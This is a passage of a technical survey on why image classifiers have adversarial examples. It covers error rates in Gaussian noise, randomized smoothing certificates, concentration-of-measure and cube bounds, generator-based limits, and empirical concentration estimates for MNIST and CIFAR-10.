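Finding the nearest error to an image is hard, but measuring the error rate in noise only requires adding noise and counting errors. Ford and colleagues therefore proposed measuring this rate to check claims of robustness. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only flatten the loss, so a gradient search has no direction to follow and misses errors that remain. None of the defences reduced the network's error rate in Gaussian noise, so this test would have revealed the problem.

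A defence that works can also fail this check. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small changes to every pixel, but it does worse in noise than an ordinary network. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2 percent, against 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. When each pixel was turned black with probability 0.2, its accuracy was 27.5 percent, against 81.4 percent. Earlier work had found that the network compares each pixel with a threshold and so ignores changes too small to cross it. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so it pushes some pixels across the threshold. Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case in which the decision boundary is far from linear.

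### Blur, fog and contrast

Cameras produce faults other than Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues tested their networks on a benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the five strengths except in the last two rows.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 |
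|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Shot noise (grain from low light) | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 | – |
| Strongest fog | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| Strongest loss of contrast | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 | 18.0 |

Adversarial training and training on mild noise both raised average accuracy, with large gains on noise and some kinds of blur, but both greatly reduced accuracy on fog and low contrast. When the training noise was strong, the losses outweighed the gains. The half-space argument covers only noise that is equally strong in every direction. Fog changes all pixels together, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a network whose nearest errors are far away to classify foggy images accurately.

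Storing the noisy images as JPEGs, a much subtler change, could matter as much. An ImageNet network trained on noise correctly classified 57 percent of images with the strongest Gaussian noise when Ford and colleagues added the noise themselves. Its accuracy was 10 percent on the benchmark's published JPEG files, although a person can hardly see the difference.

### Is error in noise "test error"?

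The test error to which the paper's title attributes adversarial examples is error on noisy images. On the sphere, every error is a point that the data could have produced. But *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that natural images and noisy ones hardly overlap as distributions at moderately high noise levels. A network trained only on clean images could therefore classify every natural photograph correctly and still make many errors in noise. By the theorem, there would then be errors near the noisy copies of those photographs, even though the network's ordinary test error is zero.

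Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images. Ford and colleagues argue that this does not contradict the bound, because distant errors require a low error rate in Gaussian noise rather than on clean images, and adversarial training reduces the error rate in noise.

Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, objects to the family of explanations that start from a nonzero error rate, and considers Ford and colleagues' work closely related to it. His limits hold even for classifiers that make no ordinary errors. Suppose an attacker can pair a share q of the images in one class with images of a second, equally common class that are at most ε away. Once the attacker has changed the first image of a pair into the second, the two are identical, so a classifier gives them the same label and is wrong about at least one. At least a share q/2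 of all images therefore lead to errors.

Dohmatob uses the corrupted-instance definition, under which a classifier is counted as wrong even if a perturbation has truly changed an image's class and the classifier assigns the new class correctly, whereas Ford and colleagues assume that the true label stays the same. Perturbations too small to see should change the true class of few if any photographs, so Dohmatob's argument probably explains little about the errors that PGD finds.

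The word "consequence" in the title is also too strong for the evidence about clean images. For noisy copies, nearby errors provably follow from μ. For clean images, the experiments show that the two measurements are usually correlated, with MNIST as an exception, and some property of the network could cause both.

### Randomized smoothing turns the limit into a guarantee

Cohen and colleagues use the same expression in the opposite direction, to guarantee a minimum distance. They build a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image, g applies f to many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. This method is known as randomized smoothing. Mathias Lecuyer and co-authors had introduced it as a defence with a weaker guarantee.

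Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the same label with probability p, which is more than one half. Then g gives that label to every point within

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. If f is right about 99 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, R is 0.23, the same number as in Ford and colleagues' example.

The proof looks for the classifier that would make the guarantee fail soonest. Moving x by a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The vote changes only if f gives the original label to less than half of the moved cloud. Of all classifiers that give this label to a share p of the original cloud, the worst has a flat boundary directly in the path of δ, because every step then carries as many copies as possible across it. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart. For the worst classifier, the share of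 copies that keep the label is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R.

A half-space is the best arrangement of errors in the isoperimetric inequality because it makes the distance from a noisy copy to an error of f as large as possible. In the smoothing theorem it is the worst arrangement, since it minimizes how far the photograph can be moved before the vote changes. The original classifier can have an error 0.01 from a photograph while the smoothed one gives the same answer everywhere within 0.23. If f is linear with two classes, smoothing does not change it, and R is exactly the distance to its boundary.

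For other classifiers, R can be far smaller than the perturbation needed to change the vote. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier on a line that gives one answer inside a central band and the other answer everywhere else. When the noise is centered on the middle of the band, only slightly more than half of it lands outside, so R is close to zero. But more than half of the noise lands outside wherever it is centered, so no perturbation can change the vote.

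R also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least r. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, estimated p from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and allowed a 0.1 percent chance that a stated radius was too large. The table gives the best result at each radius across several noise levels.

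| Radius | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 43% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 14% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy fell to 19 percent at radius 2 and 12 percent at radius 3. These figures come from 500 images, so they are uncertain by a few percentage points. A perturbation of length 1 could change each of 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels out of 255.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, a tester can only be confident that p is above about 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of 3.8σ. Larger radii need stronger noise, which makes the network misclassify more images. The smoothed ImageNet classifier correctly classified about 57 percent of unperturbed images at σ = 0.5 and about 44 percent at σ = 1. The main text of the paper wrongly attributes the result at radius 2 to σ = 0.5, which can certify a radius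 of at most 1.9, but the appendix correctly lists it under σ = 1.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing is still one of the two leading ways to certify robustness to perturbations measured by straight-line length, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Recent work has mostly tried to ease the trade-off between small and large radii. Many smoothed classifiers now remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, before they classify the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) also lets σ vary from image to image, and proves that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. One smoothed network sets σ and certifies a radius within which σ stays the same. A second classifies the image and certifies a radius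 for the label, and the smaller of the two radii applies.

Compared with earlier methods that vary σ, this method raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6 percent at radius 0.5 and 15.7 percent at radius 1. These are relative gains, so an accuracy of 40 percent would rise to about 46. The gains on ImageNet were 8.6 and 17.1 percent at the same radii. The extra network adds about 60 percent to the computing time for each image.

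Sampling still takes a lot of computation. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. The method treats the network as linear near each image and calculates how the noise passes through it, much as the half-space formula does.

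The other leading approach uses no noise. A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of distance in the input. If the winning class's score exceeds the runner-up's by a margin M, then, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, no perturbation shorter than M/(L√2) can change the predicted class. This guarantee is certain rather than very probable, but it is useful only if L is small and known, which the network's design has to ensure. Such networks used to be small and did poorly on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet by up to 8 percent over earlier networks of this kind. Accuracy was still rising at the largest size they tried.

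## Cubes, concentrated spaces and generated images

The proofs for the sphere and for Gaussian noise depend on knowing which error set is farthest from the data, a cap and a half-space respectively. For most distributions, nobody knows the best shape. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument works without knowing the shape, as long as there is a limit on how much of the data can lie far from a large set.

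### The concentration function

Take any distribution and any measure of distance. Among all sets that contain at least half of the data, find the one that leaves the largest share of the data more than b away. That share is the concentration function,

κ(b) = 1 − (the smallest μ(A_b) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ 1/2),

where A_b consists of A and every point within b of it. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, the worst set is a hemisphere, and κ(0.1) is about 1.3 percent. On a flat sheet one metre wide, the worst set is one half of the sheet, and 40 percent of the sheet lies more than 10 centimetres from it.

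A distribution is concentrated if κ(b) is small even for a short distance b. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this in two steps to bound the distance to the nearest error.

1. Choose a distance b₁ so large that κ(b₁) is smaller than the error rate μ. Then at least half of the data lies within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, the points farther than b₁ from every error would form a set S with at least half of the data. All but a share κ(b₁) of the data would then lie within b₁ of S. The errors make up more than that share, so at least one error would be within b₁ of S, which contradicts the choice of S.
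2. The error set widened by b₁ now contains at least half of the data. Widening it by a further b₂ leaves out at most a share κ(b₂).

Therefore, at least a fraction 1 − κ(b₂) of the data lies within distance b₁ + b₂ of an error. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error set.

To get numbers, we need a formula for κ. In a normal Lévy family, named after Paul Lévy, κ(b) is at most k₁ exp(−k₂b²d), with the same constants k₁ and k₂ in every dimension. Then at least half of the data lies within

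√(ln(k₁/μ)) / √(k₂d)

of an error, which is again of the order of 1/√d. For Gaussian data scaled to a typical length of 1, both constants can be 1/2. With 1 percent errors in 500 dimensions, half of the data lies within 0.125 of an error and 99 percent within 0.250. The exact isoperimetric inequality gives 0.104 and 0.208, so the more general method costs about 20 percent.

The published theorem gives too small a distance for the second step. It puts both logarithms under one square root, but the proof requires the sum of two square roots. In the Gaussian example, the published formula puts 99 percent of the data within 0.177 of an error, but the true share is about 95 percent if the errors form a half-space. The mistake changes the constant but not the order 1/√d.

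Mahloujifar and colleagues list many normal Lévy families besides spheres and Gaussian distributions, including the solid ball, the unit cube, the set of all rotations and the set of all permutations. They suggest that natural spaces are more likely to be concentrated than not, but leave open whether the space of images is concentrated.

Data with well-separated classes is not concentrated as a whole. In the task with two concentric spheres, the inner sphere contains half of the data, and every point of the outer sphere is 0.3 away from it. For any b below 0.3, κ(b) is therefore at least one half, and the theorem gives no limit for a classifier with a 1 percent error rate. The argument still works on each sphere separately, but it then depends on the error rate on that sphere. If a classifier makes all its mistakes on the inner sphere, every point of the outer sphere can be at least 0.3 from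 the nearest error.

### Changing a few coordinates

Some inputs, such as strings of bits, have no natural Euclidean distance. The usual measure for bit strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Diochnos and colleagues had already used an isoperimetric inequality to bound the distance to an error on the uniform Boolean cube, where every string of d bits is equally likely. For a given error rate, the average distance to an error is largest when the errors are roughly all the strings with more than a certain number of ones. If a classifier gets 1 percent of strings of 10,000 bits wrong, strings are on average at most about 117 flips from an error, while two random strings differ in about 5,000 places.

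Mahloujifar and colleagues extend this to every product distribution, meaning any distribution whose coordinates are independent. The coordinates can be bits, brightness values or anything else. On average, an input is at most

√(d ln(1/μ)/2)

changed coordinates from an error. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality, which covers any quantity that changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes. If its mean is D, such a quantity falls to zero with probability at most exp(−2D²/d). The distance to the nearest error is a quantity of this kind, and it is zero exactly when the input is itself an error, which has probability μ. A large mean distance would therefore make errors rarer than they are. For 10,000 coordinates and a 1 percent error rate, the formula gives 152 changes, compared with 117 for random bits.

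The distance to the nearest error, measured in changed coordinates, grows like √d, but as a share of all coordinates it shrinks like 1/√d. Each coordinate can change by as much as the distribution allows, so a change to only a few coordinates can still be visible. The theorem also does not cover photographs, because their neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

The same inequality applies to training data, because independently drawn examples form a product distribution with one coordinate per example. Here an "error" is a training set that leads to a bad classifier. Suppose a deterministic training method has a 1 percent chance of producing a bad classifier from 50,000 random examples. An attacker who sees the whole training set can make the classifier bad every time by replacing, on average, at most 339 examples with other correctly labelled ones.

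These results show that a nearby error exists, but not that it can be found quickly. For product distributions, earlier work had found polynomial-time attacks that change a share of the coordinates that shrinks to zero as d grows. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) extends such attacks to error rates as low as one over any fixed power of d.

### Transport inequalities

Dohmatob had published another general version in 2019, before the classifier-independent limits that he set against Ford and colleagues' explanation. It applies to distributions that satisfy a transport inequality, which limits how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In its simplest form, for data with distribution P and any other distribution Q,

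average distance moved from P to Q ≤ σ√(2 × KL(Q, P)),

where the movement is the most economical possible, σ is a constant that depends on P, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

A limit on D(E) follows in a few lines. Let Q be the distribution of the classifier's errors, which is P restricted to the error set and scaled up to a total probability of one. Its divergence from P is exactly ln(1/μ). Moving P to Q takes every input to some error, so the average movement is at least the mean distance to the nearest error. Therefore

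D(E) ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/μ)).

For a 1 percent error rate, the limit is 3.03σ. A Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction satisfies the inequality with the same σ whatever the number of dimensions, and its exact limit is 2.33σ. The general formula gives a limit 30 percent higher, but it also covers distributions without symmetry if their σ is known. As with the concentration function, the inequality has to hold within each class if the classes lie far apart. If there is no test error, μ is zero and the limit is infinite.

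### The unit cube and perfect classifiers

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so an image with d pixel values is a point in the d-dimensional unit cube. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a limit for the cube that also applies to classifiers with no test error. The paper counts an image as vulnerable if the classifier gets it wrong or if a small change to the image changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the new answer is correct.

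Their main assumption is that no class crowds too much of its probability into a small volume. Let U be the highest value of a class's probability density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has a U of 1, and one spread evenly over a tenth of it has a U of 10. If the classifier assigns the class to at most half of the cube, a random image from that class is misclassified or within ε of a different answer with probability at least

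1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

At least 99.3 percent of the images in a class with a U of 1 are within a distance of 1. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10 and the share is at least 93 percent. These figures are the same in every dimension, but a distance of 1 becomes smaller relative to the typical distance between points as d grows. Two random points of the cube are about 23 apart in 3,072 dimensions and 158 apart in 150,528.

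The sets in the cube that grow least when widened are unknown and can change with their volume and with ε, so Shafahi and colleagues use the Gaussian inequality. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector gives a random point spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. The part of the cube that the classifier does not assign to the class makes up at least half its volume. Widening that part by ε corresponds to widening a Gaussian set by at least √(2π)ε, so the volume left out is at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε), which is less than exp(−πε²)/(2πε). Since the class has density at most U, the fraction of the class in the left-out region is at most U times that region's volume.

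The published theorem has exp(−2πε²) instead of exp(−πε²). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give the correct version and call the difference a typo in the theorem's statement, but the mistake is also in the appendix, where a standard formula for the tail of the normal curve has t² in place of t²/2. The published version is false in high dimension. If a plane perpendicular to a main diagonal cuts a 3,072-dimensional cube in half, about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the cube lies in one half at a distance of more than 2 from the other. The published formula allows only half as much.

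The inequality behind the theorem also gives a limit on distance that does depend on test error. If the data fills the cube evenly and a classifier gets 1 percent of it wrong, at least half of all images are within 2.33/2.51, or about 0.93, of an error, whatever the cube's dimension.

The result also covers perfect classifiers, so it does not always imply a classification error. If ten classes fill the cube with no gaps, nearly all images are close to images that really belong to another class, even when the classifier labels every image correctly. A perfect classifier can have adversarial examples in the usual sense only in parts of the cube outside the data.

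### A density that grows with the dimension

The limit is useful only if U is small compared with exp(πε²). In high dimension, U can be very large even for a class that seems to fill nearly the whole cube. Suppose a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.99. That cube's volume is 0.99^d, so U is 1/0.99^d. In 3,072 dimensions, U is about 2.6 × 10¹³, and the theorem guarantees nothing for distances below about 3.0. In 150,528 dimensions, that threshold rises to about 21.9.

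Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues write the same condition in terms of the mean squared change per coordinate, γ = ε²/d. If a class fits in a box of volume exp(−λd), then U is at least exp(λd), and the guaranteed share can be no higher than

1 − exp(−d(πγ − λ))/(2π√(dγ)).

This expression approaches 1 as d grows if γ is greater than λ/π, but becomes negative if γ is smaller, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. For the cube with sides of 0.99, λ is about 0.01, so γ has to exceed 0.0032. That is a typical change of about 14 brightness levels out of 255 at every coordinate, whatever the dimension. So when U grows exponentially, the theorem no longer shows that the relative distance shrinks.

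It does not make the class robust, however. Shrinking the cube by 1 percent shrinks every distance by 1 percent. If the classifier also assigns at most half of the smaller cube to the class, the proof works inside that cube, and at least 99.3 percent of the class is within 0.99 of a point that the classifier labels differently. The theorem fails in this example because it compares the class with the whole cube, including parts that contain no data. A large U therefore does not settle whether a robust classifier exists, since the classes must also be far enough apart.

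Shafahi and colleagues also prove that at least one vulnerable image exists under a much weaker condition. If the class occupies a volume of at least exp(−πε²)/2 and the classifier assigns it to less than half of the cube, at least one image in the class is within ε of a different answer. For an ε of 10, which changes an ImageNet photograph very little, that volume is about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷. In 150,528 dimensions, a cube with this volume has sides of about 0.998, only slightly shorter than those of the unit cube.

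If the images lie on a thin surface inside the cube, their volume is zero and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues propose adding a little uniform noise to every pixel, which gives the data a positive volume, and then applying the theorem to the noisy images. But in many dimensions, a little noise still leaves the volume tiny and U huge.

A classifier could also answer "don't know" on most of the cube and keep a small region for each class. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region. This would make the classifier less useful but would never cause a confident wrong answer.

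### Many small changes or a few large ones

The usual alternative to Euclidean distance for images is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the cube, the theorem gives the same formula for this distance, but it is of little use because the largest possible change is 1. This is not just a weakness of the proof, because if a class occupies half of the cube and its boundary is at right angles to one axis, changing every coordinate by up to 0.03 can move only 6 percent of the class across the boundary.

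The limit is stronger for a class to which the classifier assigns a small share of the cube. Suppose a class is spread evenly over one thousandth of the cube, so U is 1,000, and the classifier also assigns one thousandth of the cube to it. The more exact form of the inequality then implies that at least 23 percent of the class's images are misclassified or can be given a different label by changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255.

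Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate theorem for changes to a limited number of coordinates, using the same kind of inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use for product distributions. With probability at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/d), an image with d values is either misclassified or can be given a different answer by changing at most k values. If U = 1 and an image has 3,072 values, 128 changes are enough for 99 percent of images. For images with 150,528 values, the number rises to 893, but the share of values changed falls from 4 percent to 0.6 percent.

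### Pairing images from two classes

Dohmatob's pairing argument requires neither an error rate nor an assumption about density. It shows that the error under attack is at least q/2, where q is the largest share of one class that an attacker can pair with images of the other at most ε away. When ε is zero, only identical images can be paired, and the bound becomes the standard formula for the lowest possible error without an attack. The published formula requires each class's distribution to have a total probability of one, but Dohmatob defines each with a total of one half. Under that definition, the formula would give even perfectly separated classes an error of at least 25 percent.

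In Euclidean space the attacker can move both images of a pair to their midpoint, so images up to 2ε apart can also become identical. Two Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 6 apart give an example with an exact answer. The best classifier separates them with a plane halfway between the centres and, without an attack, is wrong on 0.13 percent of inputs. Perturbations of length 1 raise the lowest possible error to 2.3 percent, those of length 2 to 16 percent and those of length 3 to 50 percent, which is no better than guessing.

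High dimension alone does not determine whether a robust classifier exists. These figures do not depend on the dimension, although a typical point of a cloud in 3,072 dimensions is at distance 55 from its centre. If the centres stay 6 apart as d grows, the attack becomes smaller relative to the inputs, but if the distance between the centres grows like √d, the attack has to grow with it.

Dohmatob also describes an algorithm that finds the best pairing for a finite sample of images. In high dimension, sampled images are usually far from one another even if the full distributions are close, so the algorithm finds few pairs and can underestimate the unavoidable error.

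### Images from a smooth generator

Some neural networks generate images from random numbers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) used such networks in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* to apply Gaussian geometry to realistic images. A generator g takes a vector z of k independent standard normal numbers, called the latent vector, and produces an image g(z) with d pixel values. Their theorem assumes that g is smooth, meaning that a small change to z changes the image only a little. In the simplest case, moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

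Any classifier of images also divides the latent space into classes, because each z gets the label of the image g(z). The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows how much of the latent space lies near a boundary between these classes, and the smoothness of g turns distances there into distances between images. If no class has more than half of the probability, the share of images within η of a generated image with a different label is at least

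1 − √(π/2)·exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For a distance of 2L this is 83 percent. The formula is simplified, and the full version depends on the number of classes. Half of the images are within 0.67L of a change of label when there are two equally common classes, and within 0.36L when there are ten, because a smaller class has more of its probability near its boundary.

Whether these distances are small depends on k and L. A latent vector has a typical length of √k. If the images have the same typical length, L is 1 and there are ten classes, the median distance is at most 3.6 percent of an image's length with 100 latent numbers, and at most 0.36 percent with 10,000. The calculation does not use the number of pixels directly.

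The limit is exact if g preserves distances and a flat boundary divides the latent space into two classes. A boundary with many separate pieces makes a classifier much less robust. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this by dividing the latent space into a checkerboard of unit cubes that alternate between two classes. With 100 latent numbers, more than 99 percent of points are within 0.05 of the other class, compared with 4 percent for a single flat boundary through the centre.

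The theorem applies even to a classifier with no test error, because it covers every change of label. It therefore also applies to human vision, if we treat a person as a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues infer that if small changes to natural images cannot fool people, then those images cannot be described by the kind of generator the theorem assumes, a smooth one with a very high-dimensional latent space. In that case, either natural images have few independent factors of variation, or small changes to these factors sometimes change the image abruptly.

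### Changes that leave the generated images

The perturbed image in this theorem must be one that the generator can produce. An attacker can usually choose any image, so the nearest image with a different label may be much closer. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a classifier can avoid most of this extra weakness by finding the nearest image to the input that the generator can produce and returning that image's label.

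Suppose an attacker moves a generated image x by a distance r, and the modified classifier replaces the result with the nearest generated image. This replacement is at most r from the perturbed image, so it is at most 2r from x. If the label changes, the original classifier labels some generated image within 2r of x differently from x. The smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the modified classifier's label is therefore at least half the distance from x to the nearest generated image that the original classifier labels differently. The method requires an accurate generator and a reliable search for the nearest generated image.

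The same geometry implies that different classifiers share adversarial examples. If two classifiers disagree on 2 percent of generated images and neither assigns more than 48 percent of them to any one class, then at least 94 percent of the images each have a perturbation of length at most 3L that changes both classifiers' answers. This may explain why attacks on one network often work on another, although the theorem guarantees a shared perturbation only at distances where nearly every image is already vulnerable.

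The distribution of real images does not exactly match a generator's. If matching the two requires moving images by an average distance δ, the upper bound on the mean distance to a change of label rises by δ. For ten equally common classes, the bound becomes 0.47L + δ. This bound is useful only if δ is small compared with the perturbations of interest, and a generator can produce convincing pictures even when δ is too large.

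### Trained networks on generated images

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with results from six networks. They trained one generator on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and another on CIFAR-10. Each generator takes 100 latent numbers as input. The table gives the distance within which the label changes for a quarter of images, as a percentage of the average length of a latent vector or an image. In the last column, the image can change in any way.

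| Dataset and network | Test error | Latent space | Generated images only | Any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: upper limit | – | 1.6 | 36 | 36 |
| Two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.61 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10: upper limit | – | 1.6 | 10 | 10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.023 |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
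| Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

In the latent space, the measured distance to a change of label is about 40 percent of the limit for the SVHN networks and 16 to 23 percent for the CIFAR-10 networks. These distances are much farther below the limit than those Gilmer and colleagues found for most networks on the sphere. The search for a change of label can only overstate the distance, so the true gap may be larger.

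Among generated images, the gap is a factor of 11 or 12 on SVHN and 12 to 21 on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap probably comes from a loose limit rather than from the networks. The estimate of the smoothness constant L has to cover nearly all directions in the latent space, including those in which the image changes fastest. If the image changes more slowly in the directions that lead to another class, no classifier can reach the limit. The gap is three to five times larger when distance is measured between images than when it is measured in the latent space, which suggests roughly how much the estimate of L adds to the gap.

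If the attacker can use any image, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fall short of the limit by a factor of more than 400. Adversarial training reduces this factor to 50. Compared with the ordinary Wide ResNet, it makes the distance to the nearest error ten times as large when any image is allowed, but only 1.4 times as large when the image must come from the generator. Most of its benefit in this comparison is therefore against images the generator cannot produce.

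Fawzi and colleagues observe that the ratio between the last two columns approaches the factor of 2 in their theorem as the classifier becomes more complex. This is true on SVHN, where the ratio falls from 8.5 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10, however, it is about 21 for VGG and 30 for the ordinary Wide ResNet.

### One generator for each class

A single smooth generator has to pass through intermediate images between one class and another. If each class has its own generator, there can be a gap between the classes that allows a perfect classifier to be robust. Fawzi and colleagues treat such a conditional generator as non-smooth. Their theorem allows sudden jumps, but the limit then includes the size of the largest jump, so it does not restrict robustness to smaller perturbations.

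When a classifier has some test error, the distance to the nearest error is again limited, whatever the gap. Suppose the generator for one class changes the image by at most L per unit of latent distance, and a classifier gets 1 percent of that class wrong. By the Gaussian inequality, at least half of the class lies within 2.33L of an error. This bound does not depend on the latent vectors of the other classes. Zhang, Chen, Gu and Evans studied conditional generators in a follow-up.

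### Test error, distance and scale

The theorems differ in what they require of the classifier and in how their distances change with the dimension.

| Result | Is test error needed? | Distance | Effect of a higher dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues, concentrated spaces | Yes | Any for which the data is concentrated | Relative distance shrinks like 1/√d in normal Lévy families |
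| Dohmatob, transport inequalities | Yes | The one in the transport inequality | Absolute distance is constant if σ is, and relative distance shrinks if inputs get longer |
| Shafahi and colleagues, unit cube | No | Mainly Euclidean | Absolute distance is constant and relative distance shrinks like 1/√d if U stays bounded |
| Dohmatob, paired classes | No | Any | Depends on how the distance between the classes changes |
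| Fawzi and colleagues, one smooth generator | No | Euclidean in the latent space, any norm between images | Relative distance shrinks like 1/√k if L stays constant and image length grows like √k |

Dohmatob lists the work of Shafahi and colleagues among the explanations that start from ordinary test error, but their theorem also covers classifiers that make no test errors. If a limit on robustness depends on test error, training a more accurate classifier can improve robustness, although on concentrated data the error rate has to fall exponentially to keep the relative distance fixed. A limit that holds even for a perfect classifier can be raised only by changing the data or the task.

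The generator theorem also distinguishes the number of pixels, d, from the number of independent ways in which images vary, k. Enlarging a picture by replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of copies multiplies d by four but leaves k unchanged. The distances between pictures and the pictures' own lengths both double, so the relative limit stays the same.

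## Measured limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10

The distribution of real images has no known formula, so researchers cannot use the theorems for spheres, cubes and smooth generators to determine how far a classifier's errors could be from those images. They can estimate this distance from samples by looking for a set that contains a given share of the images, say 1 percent, and lies as far as possible from the rest. If every such set is close to most images, any classifier with that error rate must have errors close to most images. Finding a single distant set is enough to show that the geometry of the data does not force errors to be near.

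### A distant error set for handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to find a distant set for MNIST. PCA finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. About 100 of MNIST's 784 directions account for most of its variation, whereas a sphere varies equally in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues placed a plane at right angles to the direction of greatest variation, with 1 percent of the training images beyond it. The half-space beyond the plane also contained 1 percent of the test images, and the average distance from a test image to the half-space was 6.59.

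That is much farther than the sphere theorem would allow. Every image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, lies within a distance of 14 from the uniform mid-grey image. If the digits covered a sphere of radius 14 evenly, the mean distance to an error set covering 1 percent of it would be at most about 1.2.

The distance to a half-space depends heavily on its direction. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The half-space there contained only 0.01 percent of the images, and its mean distance was 0.084. It had a hundredth of the errors of the earlier half-space but was nearly eighty times closer. On a sphere, by contrast, all half-spaces with the same share of the data are equally far away, and those with a smaller share are always farther.

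| Error set on MNIST | Error rate | Mean distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space along the direction of greatest variation | 1.0% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The adversarially trained network makes twice as many errors as the ordinary one, yet its nearest errors are almost four times as far away. So on MNIST, the distance to the nearest error can grow while test error rises. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that, for the sphere, only a lower error rate can make a classifier much more robust, but they acknowledge that this does not carry over to MNIST.

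The figure of 5.0 is probably too high, because it comes from a gradient search and the network's pixel thresholds leave little gradient to follow. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller, but noted that outside attempts to refute the network's robustness had failed. A simple formula gives the exact distance to the half-space, so no search is needed.

The half-space is a geometrically possible error set, but not the error set of any trained network. A classifier with exactly these errors would classify every digit on one side of the plane correctly and every digit on the other side incorrectly. A learning algorithm may be unable to produce a classifier like this.

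### Estimating the limit from a sample

Later work estimated limits on robust accuracy, the share of images that have no error within a distance ε. For classifiers with an error rate of at least α, the best possible robust accuracy is

1 − (the smallest μ(E_ε) over all sets E with μ(E) ≥ α),

where E_ε is the error set widened by ε. This is the concentration function again, with an error rate α in place of one half. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, were the first to estimate it from images with a proof that the estimate converges to the true value.

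A search that allowed error sets of any shape would fail. It could choose a set made of tiny regions around each of 100 images in a sample of 10,000. This set would contain 1 percent of the sample, and widening it by a small ε would add no other sampled image. But a new image would almost never land in one of these regions, so the true error rate would be practically zero. The researchers therefore have to limit the search to simple shapes and check the result on images that the search did not use.

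For perturbations that change each pixel by at most ε, Mahloujifar and colleagues built error sets out of boxes:

1. They ranked the training images by the distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, so that images in crowded regions came first.
2. They divided the most crowded images into T clusters and enclosed each cluster in a box.
3. They counted everything outside the boxes as an error.
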